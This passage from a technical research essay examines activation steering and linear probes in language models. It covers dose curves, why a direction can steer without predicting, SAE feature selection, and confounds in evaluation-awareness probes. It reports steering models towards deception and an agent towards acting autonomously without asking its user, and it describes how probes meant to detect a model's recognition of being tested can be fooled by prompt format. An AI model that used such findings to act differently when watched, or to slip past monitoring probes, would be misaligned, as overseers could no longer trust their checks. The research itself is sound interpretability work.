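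Agreement between the examples is a more promising predictor. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studied 36 sets of two-choice questions about a model's behaviour and personality, using Llama 2-7B-Chat. It took the difference in activations for each pair of examples and measured its cosine similarity to the other differences and to the final steering vector. For example, differences of (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have an average of (1, 0), and each has a similarity of 0.995 to that average. For differences of (1, 0) and (0, 1), the similarity is 0.71. Steering was more reliable for behaviours with high agreement.

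Braun also found that steering worked more reliably when the positive and negative examples were well separated along the vector. The apparent conflict with Bas and Novak may come from differences in measurement. One of Braun's measures of separation, the discriminability index, divides the gap between the averages by the spread within each group, so a gap of 4 with a spread of 1 counts for more than a gap of 10 with a spread of 10. Braun also measured success with multiple-choice answers, whereas Bas and Novak scored free text. His result suggests that the standard deviation is a better unit than raw distance for predicting steerability as well as for stating a dose.

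Braun found that vectors built from differently worded training prompts pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. He concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. If so, improving how the vector is built would help only to a limited extent.

How well steering works also depends on the behaviour. In Bas and Novak's experiments, steering slightly outperformed prompting the same model for personality traits (a trait score of 90.8 compared with 87.9) and for misaligned behaviours such as deception (71.3 compared with 69.4). It did far worse than prompting for impersonating public figures (51.4 compared with 89.1). Apparently, steering along one direction can strengthen a general tendency but can't supply the facts needed to impersonate someone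 like Marie Curie. Several of the behaviours that concern safety researchers, including sycophancy and hallucination, were among the easiest to steer.

### Keeping the dose natural

Activation capping is the most developed way to keep steering within natural levels, since Lu and colleagues based their threshold for the Assistant Axis on recorded projections. The size of each correction depends on how far the activation is past that threshold, so it can still be large, but it never moves the projection beyond a level that the model often reaches without steering.

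Researchers can get closer to natural variation by copying a projection from one real rollout into another. If s* is the projection in a run where the model misbehaved, they can set the projection at the same point of a well-behaved run to that value:

h′ = h + (s* − h · v)v

If this makes the second run go wrong more often, then a shift that actually occurred along the direction was large enough to affect the behaviour. The two runs should start from the same prompt and have reached a similar point, such as the same number of failed attempts at a coding task.

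Both methods keep the projection within its natural range, but the activation as a whole may still be unusual. Similarly, a height of 190 centimetres and a weight of 45 kilograms both occur among adults, but rarely in the same person. Copying the entire activation would avoid this mismatch, but it would also copy everything else that differed between the runs, so the result would no longer isolate the effect of one direction.

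The simplest improvement is to publish a full dose curve, which needs no new method. Researchers should report σ, include doses of one or two standard deviations, and show results for random vectors and a test of general ability at every dose. This would require many runs. If the true misconduct rate at one standard deviation were 0.24 percent, as in the log-odds example, researchers would need about 1,200 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case.

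## Why can a direction steer a behaviour without predicting it, or the reverse?

Monitoring and steering measure different properties of a direction, so they can disagree even when both experiments are sound. The effect of steering depends on how the rest of the model responds when activations are shifted along the direction. Whether the projection onto that direction predicts the behaviour also depends on how activations vary without steering, because other influences on the behaviour may vary with the projection. Even in a simple linear model, a direction can steer a behaviour without predicting it, or predict it without steering it. A mismatch can also come from a poorly chosen direction or a flawed experiment, and researchers can test for most of these problems.

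### One direction in a linear model

Suppose the strength of a behaviour, B, is a weighted sum of the entries of one activation:

B = w · h

Steering replaces h with h + αv, which changes the behaviour by

w · (h + αv) − w · h = α(w · v)

This change is the same for every prompt, however much h varies between rollouts.

In monitoring, the researcher leaves h alone and compares v · h with B across rollouts. The covariance matrix Σ describes how h varies, with the variance of each entry on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere. The covariance between the projection and the behaviour is vᵀΣw, so their correlation is

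ρ = vᵀΣw / √(vᵀΣv × wᵀΣw)

If all entries varied equally and independently, this would be the cosine similarity between v and w, and the best steering directions would also be the best predictors. But real activations vary much more along some directions than others.

The direction v = (1, 1)/√2 steers without predicting when w = (1, 0), so that only the first entry affects the behaviour, and the entries have variances of 1 and 4 and a covariance of −1. A push of size 1 along v raises B by 0.71. But Σw = (1, −1), so vᵀΣw = (1 − 1)/√2 = 0, and the projection onto v is uncorrelated with B. On average, the second entry falls by 1 when the first rises by 1, which leaves the projection unchanged. With a covariance of −1.5, the correlation would be −0.35, so higher projections would accompany less of the behaviour although steering along v still increased it.

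The reverse case uses the same w and variances, with v = (0, 1) and a covariance of 1.8. The correlation is then 1.8/√(4 × 1) = 0.9, and w · v = 0. The second entry rises with the first, so it predicts the behaviour well, but changing it has no effect on the behaviour.

A direction can also predict a behaviour poorly because activations hardly vary along it. If w = (1, 1) and the activation's two entries are independent with variances of 0.01 and 1, adding the same amount to either entry changes the behaviour equally, but the first entry's correlation with the behaviour is 0.10 and the second's is 0.995.

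Directions built from the behaviour itself avoid the most extreme mismatches between steering and prediction. If activations follow a bell curve and a researcher sorts rollouts by whether B is high or low, the difference in means points along Σw. Adding it must increase the behaviour, because w · Σw is the natural variance of B. In the second example, Σw = (1, 1.8). Adding a vector of length 1 in this direction raises B by 0.49, and activations along the direction correlate with B at 0.94. This may partly explain why Jalal-Kamali's direction, built from a model's own responses, both predicted and controlled its clarifying questions. TH-16 came from prompts that describe tests, so nothing guaranteed that it would do both, and it steered the section sign without predicting it.

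### Where the linear model breaks down

The model assumes that the behaviour depends only on one activation. In reality, information also reaches the output through other tokens and layers. If e stands for everything that affects the behaviour by another route, then B = w · h + e, and the covariance between the projection and the behaviour becomes

vᵀΣw + Cov(v · h, e)

Because of the second term, a direction can predict the behaviour even when steering along it has no effect on it, and the guarantee for the difference in means no longer holds.

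Σ also differs between sets of prompts. In the first example, changing the covariance from −1 to 1 raises the correlation from 0 to 0.76, while the effect of steering stays the same. A direction can therefore predict a behaviour on one benchmark but not on another, even if the model uses it the same way in both.

Finally, behaviours often have thresholds, and steering can push activations outside the range where a straight line is a good approximation. For small pushes, the approximation can be good. For each of 14 directions, Sadeghi and Becker predicted the steering effect using the direction's cosine similarity to the difference in means and the strength they could apply without exceeding a small, fixed side effect. The predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.91 to 1.00 in three models. They were more accurate for the ranking of the directions than for the size of the effects,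 particularly in Gemma-3-12B, where one probe-like direction for truthfulness had 64 percent of the effect of the difference in means instead of the predicted 33 percent.

### Directions that detect and directions that control

A good probe may use parts of an activation that have nothing to do with the concept. Suppose the first entry contains a concept y plus background variation n, such as the formality of the text, and the second contains only the background:

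h = (y + n, n)

The best probe subtracts the second entry from the first, which leaves exactly y, so it points along (1, −1). The difference in means points along (1, 0), because only the first entry moves when the concept changes. Pushing along the probe also lowers the second entry, which a change in the concept never does. The difference in means steers better if later layers use only the first entry, but the probe steers better if they also subtract the second to remove the background.

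Researchers who study brain recordings face the same problem. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014) gives the example of a surgeon who needs to know where a brain function originates before deciding where to remove tissue. The weights of an accurate decoder don't show this, because some of them may only cancel noise. Multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix helps recover the underlying pattern. In the example above, this turns (1, −1) into a multiple of (1, 0).

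Sadeghi and Becker found that the difference in means was clearly better than probe directions for steering truthfulness. Their best probes distinguished true from false answers with an AUC of 0.96 to 0.97, but probe-like directions near the optimum changed the model's preference for true answers only 21 to 64 percent as much as the difference in means did, with the same side effect. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference in means. Directions between the two steered 27 to 56 percent better, but this advantage disappeared in two of the three models when they used the same texts for reading and steering. Testing detection and control on different texts can therefore account for part of an apparent difference between them.

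SAE features show a similar division. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives features in two Gemma 2 models an input score and an output score. Both scores use the 20 tokens that a feature's decoder vector most directly promotes. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are among those 20. The output score measures how likely the model becomes to produce one of those 20 when the feature is amplified on a neutral prompt.

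Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. One feature in layer 8 responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score near zero. Amplifying it had no useful effect, and at high strength the model repeated "school", as if continuing from "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it produced fluent text about a girl's messy hair. In general, features in the first half of the model had high input scores, and those in the last third had high output scores.

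Choosing features by output score improved steering, but by less than the headline two- to threefold gain, which compares the filtered features with scores from an earlier study. In Arad and colleagues' own runs, filtering raised the combined score for relevance, fluency and following instructions from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20, but only from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Features in the middle layers, where much of the research on evaluation awareness and misalignment is done, had low input and output scores. They may still be useful, since a feature for an abstract trait may not promote any particular word.

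*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour does not give the best set for steering it. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found that a model's errors on medical questions could be detected from its activations, but steering along a fixed direction did not correct them.

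### Causes to check for

| Possible cause | Mismatch it can produce | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The direction records behaviour after the fact | Reads only | Read before the behaviour starts |
| The direction combines two concepts | Either | Remove one of them |
| Any push has the effect | Steers only | Use random vectors |
| Other layers compensate | Reads only | Intervene on several layers |
| The behaviour is near 0 or 100 percent | Either | Use another checkpoint or harder prompts |
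| Prompt format gives the label away | Reads only | Match the formats |

### Reading or steering too late

Once a model starts to misbehave, it also processes the text it has written, and that text may activate a direction. In Sonnet 4.5, for example, the evaluation-awareness features predicted behaviour less well when researchers measured them on the prompt alone.

To rule out this explanation, researchers can take the reading just before the behaviour starts. If the AUC falls, the later reading may have recorded the behaviour, or the outcome may not have been settled until the model was writing. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers can cut rollouts at several points before the misconduct, continue from each cut many times, and check whether the readings at the cuts predict how often the continuations end in misconduct.

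Steering can also come too late to change a behaviour. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, steered an agent built on a Qwen 3.5 model towards autonomy. With steering at every token, the average number of tool calls other than questions to the user rose from 0.30 to 2.10 per task, an effect of 1.01 standard deviations. Steering only while the model processed the prompt gave an effect of 0.61, and steering only while it wrote gave 0.02. Yap concludes that the behaviour was already settled by the time the model began to write. The result is a good reason to try steering at different stages, but with 50 tasks per condition, each estimate has a margin of error of about 0.4. It also may not apply to other models, many of which lack this model's recurrent layers.

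### Two concepts in one direction

A direction may combine one concept that affects the behaviour with another that varies a great deal but has no effect. Suppose w = (1, 0), v = (1, 1)/√2, and the entries are independent with variances of 1 and 25. Steering along v works, but the projection mostly tracks the second entry and correlates with the behaviour at only 0.20. If u is a unit vector for the unwanted concept, researchers can remove it:

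v′ = v − (v · u)u

In this example, u = (0, 1), and the remaining direction correlates perfectly with the behaviour. For TH-16, one could remove a direction for exam-style formatting and test whether the remaining direction predicts the section sign better.

Removing a known component from a vector doesn't always separate two effects. Yap built vectors for autonomy, tool use, persistence, risk-taking and deference, and found that all five mainly changed whether the agent acted independently or asked the user. Even adding the deference vector made the agent ask less. Yet the vectors for tool use and risk-taking were almost perpendicular (cosine similarity −0.017), so removing their shared component would have changed very little. Different directions can have similar effects because later layers combine them, which probably also explains Joad and colleagues' refusal directions.

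The probes behind the same two vectors were almost equally accurate, explaining about 79 percent of the variation in their labels. But only the tool-use vector made the agent use more tools, while the risk vector mostly stopped it from acting. This suggests that equally good predictors can differ in their effects, though the labels recorded whether a prompt was written to encourage or discourage the trait. The probes' accuracy therefore shows that they could sort prompts, but it is weaker evidence that they could predict what the agent would do.

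### Effects of any push

Some behaviours change under almost any disturbance. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards "unknown" on PopQA, a set of factual questions where the models could answer "I don't know". They looked at two kinds of error separately. In uncertain errors, the model rarely repeated its wrong answer in five further samples and never gave the correct one. In the other kind, at least one of the five samples was correct. The table compares their direction with a random one that had the same side effect on unrelated text.

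| Model | Uncertain errors that became "I don't know": chosen / random direction | Errors with a correct sample that became correct: chosen / random direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +44 / +7 points | 11% / 6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +30 / +9 points | 3% / 6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | +18 / +1 points | 3% / 9% |

The random direction accounts for only a small part of the first effect in Llama and Gemma, and just under a third in Qwen. The corrected answers are not good evidence that the chosen direction helps the model recall facts, because there were only 33 to 71 such errors per model and the random direction corrected about as many as the chosen one. Sadeghi and Becker suggest that the answers were nearly tied, so a small disturbance could change them. Without the random direction for comparison, one might have mistaken the 11 percent in Llama for recovered knowledge.

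One random vector can be unrepresentative, so it is safer to use several. They should match the tested direction in both length and side effects. The control can support the claim that one effect is specific to the tested vector but weaken that claim for another effect, as it did in Sonnet 4.5.

### Compensation by other layers

A later layer may undo a push or restore a component that researchers removed earlier, if the model holds the same information elsewhere. Suppose later layers cancel a fraction c of any artificial push. The effect of steering is then

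α(1 − c)(w · v)

With c = 0.9, steering has only a tenth of its direct effect, even if the natural projection is an excellent predictor.

The Assistant Axis may be an example, because capping it at one layer was not enough. But capping it at more layers also makes a larger total change, so a fair test would compare applying the same total change at one layer with spreading it across several.

Researchers can also intervene at a single layer and measure the projection at a later one. If the projection has returned to its unsteered value, later layers have compensated. If it is still shifted but the behaviour hasn't changed, the direction is more likely to be a by-product. This check needs no extra intervention, but it does require a direction that represents the same concept at the later layer.

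### Behaviour that almost never or almost always occurs

When a behaviour hardly varies, there is little to predict. Suppose it occurs whenever w · h exceeds a threshold and w · h follows a bell curve. Moving w · h by one standard deviation has very different effects depending on the starting rate:

| Rate without steering | Pushed down | Pushed up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.002% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 16% | 84% |
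| 99.9% | 98.2% | 99.998% |

If a behaviour occurs in 0.1 percent of unsteered rollouts, a sample of 1,000 would contain about one case, too few to estimate an AUC. Steering three standard deviations along the direction would still raise the rate to about 46 percent. The direction would then appear to steer the behaviour without predicting it, although the same quantity determines the behaviour in both experiments. If the behaviour occurred in 99.9 percent of unsteered rollouts, a researcher who only steered upward would wrongly conclude that steering had no effect.

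This is why Anthropic looked for natural variation in an earlier checkpoint of Sonnet 4.5. Changing the prompts can also help. Donnelly and colleagues' model wrote its section sign in 99.9 percent of answers on TruthfulQA, which left almost no answers without the sign for comparison. On different versions of SG-Bench, a set of safety tests, the rate ranged from 1.1 to 19.8 percent. The higher rates provide enough cases for a useful comparison, but a new checkpoint or set of prompts may also change Σ or w, so an AUC from the new setting doesn't establish how well the direction predicts in the old one.

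### Labels that follow from the format

A direction can also seem to detect a concept when it only detects the format of the prompt. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested this by varying the source and format of prompts separately. A standard probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary user messages of similar length. Another model then rewrote user messages as benchmark-style questions without mentioning a test. Devbunova trained a second probe on all four combinations of source and format, so that format alone no longer indicated the source.

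| Prompts | Classified as evaluation by the standard probe | Classified as evaluation by the balanced probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational text from a dialogue benchmark | 0% | 100% |
| User messages | 0% | 0% |
| User messages in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's output tracked the format almost perfectly. Rewriting user messages in a formal, academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so the probe wasn't just responding to formal language.

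Devbunova concludes that the balanced probe learned to recognise the evaluation context, but this is less certain because its test prompts came from the same datasets as its training prompts. All the conversational evaluation prompts were opening turns from one dialogue benchmark, so the probe may have learned to recognise that benchmark's style. Neither probe classified any prompt from the safety tests HarmBench and AdvBench as an evaluation. Testing the balanced probe on datasets it wasn't trained on would show whether it had learned anything more general.

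Researchers who want to predict a model's behaviour, and not just the source of a prompt, should also calculate the AUC separately within each format (or, on BBH, for each first word). If a direction still predicts the behaviour within these groups, the difference in format can't be the reason.
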